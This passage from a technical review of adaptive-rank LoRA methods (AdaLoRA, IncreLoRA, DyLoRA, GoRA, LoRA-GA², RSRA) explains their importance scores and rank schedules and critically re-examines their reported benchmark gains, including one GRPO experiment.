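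Ū(t) = β₂ Ū(t−1) + (1 − β₂) |I(t) − Ī(t)|

s(t) = Ī(t) · Ū(t)

Ī is the smoothed sensitivity, and Ū measures how much the sensitivity fluctuates. Both β values are 0.85, so the averages mostly reflect the last seven or so batches.

Multiplying by Ū gives higher scores to weights whose sensitivity is more uncertain, an idea from earlier work on pruning. A weight whose sensitivity is exactly 0.010 in every batch therefore ends up with a score of zero, while one that alternates between 0.005 and 0.015 scores about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. In practice, every weight's sensitivity fluctuates from batch to batch. If the fluctuations are proportional to the sensitivity, s is roughly proportional to the square of the sensitivity.

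The score of a triplet combines its three parts:

S = s(λ) + mean of s over the column of P + mean of s over the row of Q

Because the formula uses means, a triplet in a wide MLP matrix doesn't score higher just for having longer vectors.

### One pruning step

If three matrices start at rank 3 and the budget for this step is six triplets, AdaLoRA compares all nine triplets in one list and keeps the six with the highest scores.

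| Matrix | Triplet scores | Kept | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Up | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 3 |
| Down | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 2 |

The query matrix has the highest single score but ends with the lowest rank, because its other two triplets contribute little. The up matrix keeps all three of its triplets. A fourth might have been useful, but the matrix started with only three.

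AdaLoRA's budget is a number of triplets, but some triplets have more parameters than others. With the matrix sizes of Llama-3.1-8B, ranks of 2, 2 and 2 take 90,112 parameters, while ranks of 1, 3 and 2 take 100,352, or 11% more. Comparing AdaLoRA with LoRA at the same total rank can therefore favour whichever method puts more of its rank in the MLP.

To remove a triplet, AdaLoRA sets its λ to zero and leaves its two vectors in place. This allows the triplet to come back. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, p the column and q the row, then the gradient for λ is, apart from a constant,

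∂L/∂λ = pᵀ G qᵀ

which is generally not zero even when λ is. The next update can move λ away from zero, and the triplet can then earn a new score. If the second query triplet reached 0.45 by the next pruning step and nothing else changed, it would displace the down triplet at 0.4, and the ranks would become 2, 3 and 1. An ordinary LoRA component has no such way back after pruning. The gradient for its column in B is proportional to its row in A and vice versa, so once both are zero, both gradients are zero too.

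How often a triplet can return depends on the gap between pruning steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues pruned every 100 steps on their larger datasets, which gives a removed λ time to grow. On two small datasets, they pruned at every step. In the published algorithm, a removed λ would then still be zero each time its sensitivity was computed, so recovery must have been rare on those two datasets.

### The budget schedule

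The total budget stays at its starting value b₀ for a warm-up of t_i steps, then falls to the target b_T and stays there for the last t_f steps. For a run of T steps, the budget in between is

b(t) = b_T + (b₀ − b_T) · (1 − (t − t_i) / (T − t_i − t_f))³

This version is from the review by He and colleagues. The formula printed in the AdaLoRA paper has an extra t_f in the numerator, so it neither starts at b₀ nor reaches b_T.

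The starting budget is usually 1.5 times the target, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues started at twice the target for the smallest adapters. Their main test model, DeBERTaV3-base, has 72 adapted matrices, so an average final rank of 8 means 576 triplets at the end and, at the usual 1.5 times, 864 at the start.

The cubic schedule removes most of the surplus early. The budget falls to about 698 a quarter of the way through the pruning period and to 612 by the halfway point. On MultiNLI, the sentence-entailment test that Hu and colleagues also used, the settings imply a run of about 86,000 steps. Pruning runs from step 8,000 to step 36,000, and the ranks stay fixed for the remaining 50,000 steps. AdaLoRA therefore allocates rank in the first 40% or so of training and makes most of the cuts in the first quarter.

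### Results on small models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested AdaLoRA on DeBERTaV3-base, a 12-layer model with 183 million parameters that classifies text instead of writing it. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and SQuAD, in which the model marks the answer to a question in a passage. They also trained BART-large, another older model, to summarize news articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-2 in the table measures the word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary. Their LoRA baseline had adapters on every attention and MLP matrix, so AdaLoRA's advantage doesn't come from adapting more matrices.

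| Test | Adapter size | LoRA | AdaLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLUE average | 0.3M | 88.15 | 88.86 | 88.09 |
| GLUE average | 1.3M | 88.34 | 89.31 | 88.09 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 0.08% | 87.5 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 0.65% | 88.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| XSum, ROUGE-2 | 0.13% | 19.68 | 19.95 | 22.33 |
| XSum, ROUGE-2 | 2.20% | 20.72 | 21.46 | 22.33 |
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 | 2.20% | 21.84 | 21.89 | 21.28 |

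AdaLoRA did better than LoRA in every row, by up to 1.2 points. The paper's text overstates the gap on XSum at a size of 1.10%. It compares AdaLoRA's 21.13 with 19.89, which is the score of a smaller LoRA adapter. The correct LoRA score is 20.20. On MultiNLI, AdaLoRA took about 11% longer per epoch to train than LoRA and needed almost the same memory.

Much of the GLUE gain comes from small datasets. With the larger adapters, accuracy rose from 85.20 to 88.09 on RTE but only from 90.65 to 90.76 on MultiNLI. RTE has 276 validation examples, so its gain amounts to an average of eight more correct answers across five seeds. That gain accounts for more than a third of the increase in the overall average.

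AdaLoRA may also have been tuned better than the methods it was compared with. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe searching learning rates up to 0.001 for every method, but they list higher rates for AdaLoRA on three GLUE tasks (0.0012 and 0.0022). The difference could matter because He and colleagues found LoRA and its variants much more sensitive to the learning rate than to their other settings.

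Chen and Garner (2024), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation*, found smaller gains in an independent rerun that trained the same model on GLUE with five seeds. AdaLoRA averaged 88.98 against LoRA's 88.54 at a final rank of 2, and 89.09 against 88.59 at rank 4. On RTE at rank 2, LoRA scored slightly higher, with 87.29 against 87.00.

None of these experiments involved alignment training. The models chose a label, marked a passage or wrote a summary, and even BART-large is far smaller than the models in the earlier sections. The results show that adjusting rank can work, but they are little evidence of how much it would help with preference pairs or verifiable rewards. In particular, the score might behave differently in reinforcement learning, because an average over about seven batches is short when the gradients depend on which sampled attempts succeed.

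### How much moving the rank contributes

AdaLoRA differs from LoRA by using the PΛQ form with its penalty and by moving rank between matrices. The ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) separate the effects of these two changes.

| Variant | Ranks | SST-2, 0.08% | SST-2, 0.65% | MultiNLI, 0.65% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | Equal | 94.38 | 94.95 | 90.57 |
| PΛQ with penalty | Equal | 95.33 | 95.53 | 90.62 |
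| AdaLoRA without penalty | Adjusted | 95.41 | 95.10 | 90.43 |
| AdaLoRA | Adjusted | 95.64 | 96.10 | 90.77 |

On SST-2, the new form alone accounts for 0.95 of the 1.26 points gained with the smallest adapters, and for half of the gain with the largest. Adjusting the ranks added the rest, between 0.3 and 0.6 points, or three to five of the 872 validation sentences. On MultiNLI, it added 0.15 points.

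Zhang, Chen and colleagues also applied the same score and schedule to ordinary LoRA components, without the orthogonal form. At 0.65%, this beat LoRA without pruning on only one of three tasks, RTE, with 87.00 against 85.20. The two methods tied at 94.95 on SST-2, and the pruned version was slightly worse on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, with 69.57 against 69.82.

The AdaLoRA paper also found that leaving the uncertainty term out of the importance score, or ranking triplets by the size of λ alone, usually lowered results. It reports a loss of up to 0.9 points, although its table shows a gap of 1.45 on RTE. That gap amounts to only four examples, so it isn't strong evidence for the more elaborate score.

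### A Bayesian reading of the score

Chen and Garner explain why a product of weight and gradient might measure importance at all. A Bayesian network stores a distribution for each weight, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A common rule for pruning such a network is to remove weights with a low signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ| / σ

They used IVON, an optimizer that estimates σ during training. In IVON, σ shrinks as the curvature of the loss grows, and the average squared gradient approximates that curvature. Leaving out constants,

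1/σ ≈ √(mean of squared gradients), so SNR ≈ |μ| · √(mean of squared gradients)

This is close to the sensitivity |w · ∂L/∂w|. Under this interpretation, a steep gradient means that the data determine the weight precisely, and a high score marks a weight that is both large and precisely determined. The average squared gradient also approximates the diagonal Fisher information, which Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng used to select weights for reinforcement learning.

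The argument applies to the sensitivity itself but not to AdaLoRA's multiplication by Ū, which raises a weight's score when its sensitivity fluctuates more. Uncertainty about a weight, by contrast, lowers its signal-to-noise ratio.

Chen and Garner then ran AdaLoRA with several scores, all with IVON.

| Score | GLUE average, rank 2 | GLUE average, rank 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, as in AdaLoRA | 88.97 | 89.00 |
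| Signal-to-noise ratio | 89.23 | 89.01 |
| Magnitude only | 89.18 | 89.06 |
| 1/σ only | 88.95 | 88.86 |

They conclude that magnitude is the main indicator of importance, and it does perform as well as anything more complicated. But in the last row, scoring by 1/σ alone spread the rank evenly over the matrices and came within 0.02 points of the sensitivity score at rank 2 and within 0.14 at rank 4. If an even spread does about as well as an uneven one, most of AdaLoRA's advantage over LoRA probably comes from the PΛQ form. They did not run IVON with ranks fixed from the start, which would have tested this directly.

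### Answers to the rank ceiling

AdaLoRA can't raise a matrix's rank above its starting value. If every matrix starts at rank 12 and the average is to fall to 8, even the most useful matrix can have a rank of at most 12. Starting every matrix at 24 would raise that limit but also double the initial budget, to three times the target.

*IncreLoRA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds rank during training instead of removing it as AdaLoRA does. Each matrix starts at rank 1. At regular intervals, the matrices with the highest scores each gain one rank, until the total reaches the target. A matrix's score is the average sensitivity across its whole weight delta, with the same kind of smoothing as AdaLoRA. Each matrix's rank is still limited because it can gain only one rank per round, but the limit can be much higher than AdaLoRA's for the same training resources.

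Directions added late in training have less time to learn. IncreLoRA therefore keeps one spare component on every matrix, with λ fixed at 0.00001. At that value the spare has almost no effect on the model, but its vectors still train, so they have moved from their random starting point by the time the component becomes active. Each new component also gets its own learning-rate warm-up. Together with the orthogonality penalty, these measures raised accuracy on RTE from 85.92 to 88.81.

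With the smaller adapters, IncreLoRA averaged 89.51 on GLUE, compared with 89.03 for AdaLoRA. With the larger ones, the averages were 89.61 and 89.46, a gap smaller than IncreLoRA's standard deviation of 0.16 across seeds. Zhang, Li and colleagues took the AdaLoRA figures from the original AdaLoRA paper rather than running both methods under one setup.

SaLoRA learns the ranks along with the weights instead of cutting a sorted list of triplets. As He and colleagues describe it, each triplet passes through a gate, a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the triplet's trainable diagonal value. The distribution extends slightly beyond 0 and 1 before clipping, so a gate is often exactly 0, which switches the triplet off, or exactly 1. The probability that a gate is open has a simple formula, so training can adjust it by gradient descent. A penalty on the squared difference between the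 expected number of open gates and the target keeps the total near the budget. Each matrix still starts with a fixed number of triplets, which limits its rank.

Chen and Garner point out a drawback of SoRA, a related method that uses a penalty to push gates towards zero. SoRA has no explicit target for the final size, which depends on the strength of the penalty, so users may need many trial runs to meet a given budget.

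ALoRA, also in the review by He and colleagues, measures importance by experiment. It scores a component as

performance of the full model − performance without the component + performance with only that component

It then removes the lowest-scoring components, gives their rank to more important matrices and continues training. A matrix can therefore end above its starting rank. The score doesn't rely on a gradient approximation, but each component needs two extra evaluations. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, instead prune single-rank components during training, as AdaLoRA does, and report better results than several strong baselines with equally large adapters. (A better-known method of the same name separates the size of a weight change from its direction.)

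### Copying the final ranks

If the final ranks reflect what the task needs, a user could run AdaLoRA once and then give ordinary adapters the same ranks. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on SST-2 and CoLA with an average rank of 2. They recorded the final ranks from both methods, then trained new adapters with those ranks from the start. The new adapters kept the SVD-like form and the penalty.

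| Ranks from | SST-2, adjusted in training | SST-2, fixed from the start | CoLA, adjusted in training | CoLA, fixed from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IncreLoRA | 96.22 | 95.87 | 71.48 | 70.66 |
| AdaLoRA | 95.86 | 95.76 | 70.64 | 70.31 |

Fixing the ranks lowered every score, and Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the best results require adjusting the ranks during training. With AdaLoRA's ranks, however, scores fell by 0.10 and 0.33 points. These drops are too small to confirm that conclusion, since IncreLoRA's results on CoLA alone varied by 0.77 points between seeds.

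The test did not include a run with equal ranks in the same form. The closest comparison is the ablation by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, where equal ranks scored 95.18 on SST-2 at this size. AdaLoRA's pattern of ranks, kept fixed during training, scored about 0.6 points higher, which amounts to five more sentences classified correctly. But the two figures come from different studies, whose settings may differ. Recent methods fix unequal ranks before training and compare them with equal ranks more carefully, as the next section describes.

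### Which matrices receive the rank

Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that AdaLoRA consistently gave more rank to the MLP matrices and to late layers. This matches their separate experiment on MultiNLI, in which they put 0.28 million parameters on either one type of matrix or selected layers. MLP adapters did better than attention adapters, and adapters on late layers did better than those on early layers.

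The finding about the MLP needs some qualification. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that on SST-2, both AdaLoRA and IncreLoRA gave more rank to two of the four attention matrices (value and output) and to the first of DeBERTa's two MLP matrices (it has no gate projection), but not to the second.

The published parameter counts also suggest that AdaLoRA doesn't give the MLP as a whole extra rank. In DeBERTaV3-base, one unit of rank adds 1,536 parameters on an attention matrix and 3,840 on an MLP matrix. Rank 8 everywhere comes to 1.33 million, the figure listed for LoRA. AdaLoRA ends with the same total rank, 576 triplets, but its listed size is 1.27 million, so more of the triplets must be on attention matrices, where each adds fewer parameters. The MLP would then hold about 29% of the rank, slightly less than the third it would get from an even split. The listed size may be approximate,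 so this isn't conclusive, but the claim that AdaLoRA favours the MLP is safer for the first MLP matrix than for the whole MLP.

A preference for value and output over query and key fits the earlier results of Ruscio and Thompson and of Hu and colleagues.

AdaLoRA assigns more rank to late layers, which conflicts with the earlier comparisons of blocks of layers, where training only the last layers gave the worst results on mathematics and chat. A likely reason is that the tasks differ. A classifier produces its answer once, from the last layer, so a change there can affect the answer directly, whereas a language model must generate a whole response. AdaLoRA's depth pattern is therefore a poor guide to placing adapters for alignment training.

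The pattern of ranks depends on the optimizer as well as the model and the task. Chen and Garner ran AdaLoRA on MultiNLI with Adam and with IVON, using the same sensitivity score, and found a clear difference in the resulting ranks. The final ranks show which directions mattered most in one training run. Other matrices might have learned the same thing, which is also true of the matrix rankings of Shi and colleagues.

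### DyLoRA, one run for many ranks

A user who doesn't know whether rank 2 or rank 8 is enough normally has to train both. Cutting a finished rank-8 adapter down to rank 2 doesn't work, because LoRA's components have no particular order and the two that remain may do little by themselves. *DyLoRA* (Valipour, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues, 2022) changed the training so that the most useful components come first.

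At each step, DyLoRA:

1. Samples a rank b from a chosen range, such as 1 to 8.
2. Keeps only the first b rows of A and the first b columns of B.
3. Computes the output with this truncated adapter, scaled by α/b.
4. Updates the rows and columns it kept.

If all eight ranks are equally likely, the first component is used in every step, and in one step out of eight it is the only one used. The fourth is used in five steps out of eight, always with the first three. The eighth is used in only one step out of eight, and can only improve on what the first seven produce. Training therefore tends to put the most important information in the first components. The idea comes from nested dropout, a method for ordering the entries of a learned vector. The original version sums the loss over every possible cut-off, whereas DyLoRA evaluates only one per step, so it needs about as much compute as ordinary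 LoRA.

An optional "frozen" mode updates only the b-th row and column, to avoid overwriting the earlier ones. It takes less compute but is less accurate.

Valipour and colleagues tested DyLoRA on GLUE with RoBERTa-base, another small classifier. They trained adapters for use at ranks up to 8, then cut them to lower ranks and measured the average score.

| Rank in use | LoRA, cut down | DyLoRA, frozen mode | DyLoRA |
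| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.90 | 82.86 | 84.22 |
| 2 | 66.45 | 82.73 | 84.97 |
| 4 | 80.00 | 84.10 | 85.53 |
| 8 | 85.27 | 84.35 | 85.44 |

DyLoRA's score drops by about one point between rank 8 and rank 1, while ordinary LoRA's drops sharply. The low LoRA scores show that LoRA fails when it is cut down to rank 1 after training, not that it fails when trained at rank 1. Another table in the same paper gives results for LoRA trained separately at each rank, and on three tasks it uses the same measure as the DyLoRA results.

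| Rank | QQP, LoRA | QQP, DyLoRA | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, DyLoRA | CoLA, LoRA | CoLA, DyLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89.14 | 88.37 | 93.58 | 93.23 | 61.84 | 57.93 |
| 2 | 89.96 | 89.33 | 94.15 | 93.81 | 57.78 | 59.91 |
| 4 | 90.33 | 89.80 | 94.38 | 94.40 | 61.57 | 59.81 |
| 8 | 90.69 | 89.91 | 94.84 | 94.36 | 63.81 | 59.51 |

LoRA trained for a specific rank scores higher than DyLoRA in ten of the twelve comparisons, usually by less than a point. The CoLA results are too erratic to support much of a conclusion, since LoRA scores four points lower there at rank 2 than at rank 1. Training once for many ranks seems to lower scores slightly, which Valipour and colleagues acknowledge, but they estimate that DyLoRA is four to seven times faster than training a separate adapter for each rank.

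Someone post-training a larger model would most likely use DyLoRA to find out how much rank the data needs. One run gives a curve of quality against rank, and the user can then train an ordinary adapter at the rank where the curve flattens. *QDyLoRA* (Rajabzadeh, Valipour and colleagues) extends the method to large language models with quantized weights, the setting for which Dettmers and colleagues designed QLoRA.

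DyLoRA orders the directions within each matrix's adapter by usefulness, but doesn't decide how to divide a rank budget between matrices. For example, it makes the query adapter's first direction more useful than its second, but doesn't compare the query adapter's second direction with the up adapter's seventh. The evaluations report one rank for the whole model. A user could cut each matrix's adapter to a different rank, but would need a separate rule for choosing the ranks, such as AdaLoRA's scores. They would also have to check that the truncated adapters still work together in a combination of ranks that may never have occurred in training.

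## Setting unequal ranks before training, and comparing them with equal ranks

AdaLoRA adjusts ranks during training. In He and colleagues' review of LoRA variants, it took 2.6 times as long as ordinary LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B. Some newer methods instead probe the model for a few minutes, assign each matrix a rank and then train ordinary LoRA adapters. These methods could be compared with equal ranks by changing only the list of ranks, but most published comparisons also change the adapters' starting values, or use one learning rate that may suit one method better than another.

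### GoRA and gradients on a small sample

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GoRA*, compute the gradient G of the loss for each frozen matrix W on a small part of the training data. Each matrix gets the score

I = average of |W ⊙ G| over its entries

This is AdaLoRA's sensitivity, applied to the pretrained weights instead of the adapter's. If p is a matrix's share of the total score and its two widths are m and n, its rank is

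r = P · p / √(m + n), with P = r_ref · (sum of √(m + n) over all matrices)

rounded to a whole number and kept between a minimum and a maximum. The reference rank r_ref sets the budget. (The review prints P without the square root. Equal scores on square matrices of width 4,096 would then give about 90 times the reference rank, so the root is probably just missing. The successor method below uses it.)

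Unequal ranks can give more or fewer adapter parameters than equal ranks, even with the same reference rank. For one query matrix and one up matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, a reference rank of 8 gives a P of 8 × (90.5 + 135.8), or about 1,810. If the up matrix has 75% of the score, it gets rank 10 and the query matrix gets rank 5. Together, their adapters have 225,280 parameters, 6% more than two adapters of rank 8. If the query matrix has 75% of the score instead, it gets rank 15 and the up matrix gets rank 3, which gives 16% fewer parameters than equal ranks.

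This score may also be unsuitable for adapters. Sensitivity estimates the effect of removing the existing weights, but an adapter only changes them, and the benefit of a small change depends on the gradient, not on the size of the weights. A matrix with small weights and large gradients could benefit most from an adapter and still get a low rank.

GoRA scored 5.88 points higher than LoRA on GLUE with T5, an older language model, and 5.13 points higher on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B. But GoRA also uses the gradient to set the adapters' starting values, so these gains reflect the combined effect of unequal ranks and different starting values.

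### LoRA-GA², which adds the gradient's effective rank

He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, separate the two changes and argue that sensitivity alone is a poor guide to rank, because it doesn't measure how many directions the gradient is spread across. Suppose the weight matrix W is the 4 × 4 identity. One possible gradient G has a 4 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and another is also the identity. The sensitivity, which is the average of |W ⊙ G|, is 0.25 in both cases. A rank-1 adapter can match the first gradient exactly, but can capture only a quarter of the squared norm of the second.

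Their measure of the number of directions is the effective rank:

erank(G) = exp( −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ )

where qᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. It is 1 for the first gradient in the example and 4 for the second. Effective rank alone misleads in a different way. Dividing a gradient by 1,000 leaves its effective rank unchanged, so a matrix that barely affects the loss could get as much rank as one that affects it strongly. Sampling noise also spreads a gradient over many directions, so a high value can partly mean that the probe used too little data.

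LoRA-GA² rescales each of the two measures so that the matrix with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. It then multiplies the two and applies the rank formula above. The matrix with the lowest effective rank therefore gets a combined score of zero, and so the minimum rank, even if it is the most sensitive matrix in the model.

The method gets its gradients by training the full model for 64 steps with a memory-saving optimizer and averaging the gradients from those steps. It then restores the original weights. The average covers the early part of training, whereas GoRA measures gradients only at the starting point. On Llama-3.1-8B, the whole preparation took about 6 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for the LoRA training itself.

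The ablations show how much the ranks contributed. He and Fan put adapters only on the attention matrices, with a reference rank of 8 and ranks between 4 and 32. They ran three seeds. In the table, a gradient-based start means the adapters begin along the strongest directions of the averaged gradient.

| Start | Ranks | GSM8K | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LoRA | Equal | 67.78 ± 1.25 | 43.09 ± 0.35 |
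| Ordinary LoRA | Both measures | 68.92 ± 0.12 | 48.37 ± 2.50 |
| Gradient-based | Equal | 72.40 ± 1.32 | 48.88 ± 0.63 |
| Gradient-based | Sensitivity only | 72.98 ± 0.65 | 48.17 ± 2.28 |
| Gradient-based | Effective rank only | 73.51 ± 0.51 | 48.78 ± 1.00 |
| Gradient-based | Both measures | 73.94 ± 0.48 | 49.85 ± 0.33 |

With the gradient-based starting values, unequal ranks added 1.54 points on GSM8K and 0.97 on HumanEval. The GSM8K gain is about 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but weak evidence with only three seeds. Setting ranks by sensitivity alone, the measure GoRA uses, added 0.58 points on GSM8K but lowered HumanEval by 0.71. Most of the improvement over LoRA on GSM8K came from the starting values.

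The HumanEval results are harder to interpret. Unequal ranks added 5.28 points with ordinary initialization, more than five times the gain with gradient-based initialization. One explanation is that the plain LoRA baseline was undertrained, so almost any change to its updates helped.

The baseline may also come from an earlier paper. He and Fan list GSM8K scores for GoRA and LoRA that differ by 5.13 points, exactly the gap that the GoRA paper reports. On GLUE, the listed scores imply a gap of 2.67 points instead of 5.88. Two of LoRA's five GLUE scores match those of full fine-tuning, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

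### RSRA, which needs no gradients

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *RSRA*, choose ranks using only forward passes. Their method works in four steps:

1. Run 256 examples of the task through the model and compute the effective rank of the activations at each layer.
2. Add a random rank-8 change to one matrix at a time, scaled to 1% of the matrix's norm, and run the examples again.
3. Measure how far the distribution of that layer's output moved, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two distributions.
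4. Divide the rank budget between layers in proportion to effective rank, and within each layer in proportion to the movement.

Mistral-7B has 224 matrices, so an average rank of 8 gives a total rank budget of 1,792. A layer with average effective rank gets 1/32 of that, or 56. A matrix that accounts for 30% of that layer's movement would get rank 17, and one that accounts for 5% would get rank 3. Final ranks must lie between 2 and 128.

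The 1% is realistic, since the relative change averaged 1.2% in ordinary LoRA adapters that Liu and colleagues trained on three GLUE tasks. But every probe has the same rank, so the probe can't show whether a matrix would benefit from a higher rank. If a small change to a matrix already has a large effect, a low rank might be enough.

Liu and colleagues tested their sensitivity scores by removing trained adapters. On six tasks, removing the adapters from the 10% of matrices that scored highest before training raised the loss by 0.016 to 0.086 more than removing them from the lowest-scoring 10%. This is good evidence that the scores predict which matrices' adapters will matter most to the loss, but it doesn't show which adapters need more capacity and should therefore get a higher rank.

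The table gives average scores for each method. The mathematics tests used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Model and tests | Equal ranks | RSRA | AdaLoRA | GoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, commonsense | 65.63 | 65.98 | 62.31 | 54.97 |
| Mistral-7B, commonsense | 69.99 | 70.86 | 67.80 | 52.77 |
| Mistral-7B, GLUE | 74.70 | 77.58 | 75.86 | 69.28 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, mathematics | 36.97 | 38.44 | 40.04 | 29.58 |

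RSRA beat equal ranks in all four rows, by 0.35 to 2.88 points. About 70% of the GLUE gain comes from one task, MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Without MRPC, the average gain on GLUE is about 1 point. RSRA scored 84.56 on MRPC, while plain LoRA scored 68.38, exactly what a model gets by always answering yes. Plain LoRA hadn't learned the task at all. Lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason, because plain LoRA did well on much larger GLUE tasks with the same ranks.

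PiSSA, the LoRA variant that starts from a matrix's strongest directions, showed a similar recovery on QNLI, a two-way choice task. It scored 48.38, about chance, with equal ranks and 90.77 with RSRA's ranks. Plain LoRA with equal ranks scored 91.23, so RSRA's ranks probably just avoided a failed run.

The parameter budgets may not match either. Liu and colleagues list 41.94 million parameters for plain LoRA on Mistral-7B and about 25 million for RSRA. Mistral's matrices are the same sizes as Llama-3.1-8B's, so 41.94 million corresponds to rank 16, although the paper states rank 8. If the baseline did have rank 8, RSRA had about a fifth more parameters than the baseline.

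RSRA's own ablation gives little reason to make ranks very unequal. With every rank kept between 4 and 16, the model scored 85.40 on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, which was the best of 16 results. It scored 60.24 on the harder ARC-Challenge, only 0.08 below the best. Raising the maximum rank to 128 brought no consistent improvement.

### A tuned learning rate for plain LoRA

GoRA beat plain LoRA by 5 points in He and Fan's comparison, at a learning rate of 5e-5. It lost to plain LoRA by 17 points when Liu and colleagues tested Mistral on commonsense tasks, training every method at 2e-4. The models and tasks also differed, but a swing this large makes any comparison at one learning rate hard to trust.

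In their unified study, He and colleagues trained LoRA and 20 of its variants at several learning rates each. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 100,000 mathematics training examples and rank 8, they tried eight rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA, a variant with gradient-based initialization, scored 64.06 on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.82. At the best rate for each method, the top variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59 and plain LoRA 75.51, a difference of one problem out of 1,319. LoRA+ gives A and B different learning rates and leaves the ranks equal. On HumanEval, only two variants beat plain LoRA, both marginally.

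He and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the first gradients. LoRA starts B at zero, which keeps the early gradients small. A gradient-based start can make them about 100 times larger, which helps greatly at a low learning rate. Raising the learning rate gives plain LoRA much of the same benefit. In the unified study, plain LoRA scored 70.13 at 5e-5, the rate at which He and Fan compared their methods, and 75.51 at 1e-4. That increase of 5.4 points is larger than GoRA's reported gain.

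The tuned score is also higher than the 72.91 for GoRA and 73.94 for LoRA-GA² that He and Fan report with the same base model, training set and test. The comparison is imperfect because He and Fan adapted only attention matrices, while the unified study apparently adapted all seven matrix types, judging by its parameter count. The unified study also used a single fixed seed. LoRA-GA² and RSRA came out after the study, so it couldn't test them.

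The unified study is also not fully independent, since Haonan He is the first author of it, GoRA and LoRA-GA². It found that the gains mostly disappeared once plain LoRA had a suitable learning rate. If anything, his authorship makes this finding more credible, because it weakens the case for methods like his own. Neither LoRA-GA² nor RSRA has shown that its gains would remain under the same comparison.

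### Unequal ranks under GRPO

All of these experiments used supervised training. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (Sawant, 2026) tested unequal ranks in reinforcement learning. Sawant trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO for 1,000 steps. The model made four attempts at each problem and had adapters on all seven matrices in each of 28 layers. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format.

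Sawant first trained with rank 32 in every layer and recorded the size of each layer's adapter gradients. He then divided the total rank of 28 × 32 = 896 among the layers in proportion to their gradients, rounding each layer's rank to a multiple of 4. Layer 15 had the largest share of the gradient, 4.68%, which gives 0.0468 × 896 = 41.9 and therefore rank 40. Layer 26 had the smallest share, 2.15%, which gives 19.3 and therefore rank 20. All seven matrices in a layer have the same rank, so equal total ranks mean equal parameter counts here.

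| Ranks | Adapter parameters | Accuracy on 200 test problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0 | 66.0% |
| Equal, 32 | 36.9M | 74.5% |
| Proportional, 20–40 | 36.9M | 70.0% |
| Random, 16–48 | 36.9M | 67.5% |
| Proportional, reduced to 12–31 | 25.8M | 65.0% |

Sawant concludes that gradient size doesn't predict where GRPO needs capacity, but calls the result preliminary because it rests on one model, one task and one seed. That caution is warranted, because equal and proportional ranks differ by only nine problems out of 200, or 4.5 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.1 or 3.2 points, which gives the difference a standard error of about 4.5 points. The gap is therefore about one standard error, even before allowing for variation between seeds.

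The training rewards also suggest that the differences in test results are noise. By the end of training, all four runs had nearly the same reward for correct answers, 0.74 to 0.77. Sawant takes this to mean that unequal ranks harm generalization, but chance differences on a small test set could produce the same pattern.

He suggests that layers with small gradients handle things like output format and became bottlenecks when their rank was reduced. This is unlikely, because a layer cut from rank 32 to rank 20 should still have plenty of capacity for what the rewards can teach. Even with 100 attempts per step and two yes-or-no rewards for each, 1,000 steps would supply only 200,000 bits of information, and the adapters have 36.9 million parameters.

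If the gap is real, unequal learning speeds are a more plausible explanation. A fixed α/r makes the early updates grow with the rank, as in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues. Sawant kept α/r at 2 in every layer so that the ranks wouldn't change the effective learning rate, but this made layers with higher ranks learn faster.

We can't tell from the random run whether the gradient measurements contain useful information. Proportional ranks solved only five more problems than random ranks. Sawant describes the random ranks as a shuffled version of the proportional ones, but shuffling would have kept the range at 20–40, and the random ranks ranged from 16 to 48. They were more unequal, which alone could explain why they did worse.

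### Why higher rank attracts more gradient

Sawant measured gradients during the runs with unequal ranks. Each layer's share of the gradient had risen or fallen with its rank, and the ratio between the largest and smallest share rose from 2.17 to 3.00. In the random run, the correlation between a layer's rank and its gradient share was 0.97, although the ranks had nothing to do with the original gradients. Sawant describes a feedback loop in which more rank brings a layer more gradient, which makes the layer look even more important.

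Most of this follows from how he measured the gradient. As in the kernel argument, the gradient for B is (α/r) G Aᵀ. A has one row per unit of rank, so at a fixed α/r the gradient's norm grows roughly as √r even if G stays the same. The table compares the shares this predicts, ignoring small changes in the total, with the measured shares.

| Layer | Share at rank 32 | New rank | Predicted share | Measured share |
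| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 4.53% | 40 | 5.06% | 5.12% |
| 24 | 2.23% | 20 | 1.76% | 1.71% |
| 1 | 3.09% | 48 | 3.78% | 4.21% |
| 10 | 3.93% | 16 | 2.78% | 2.85% |

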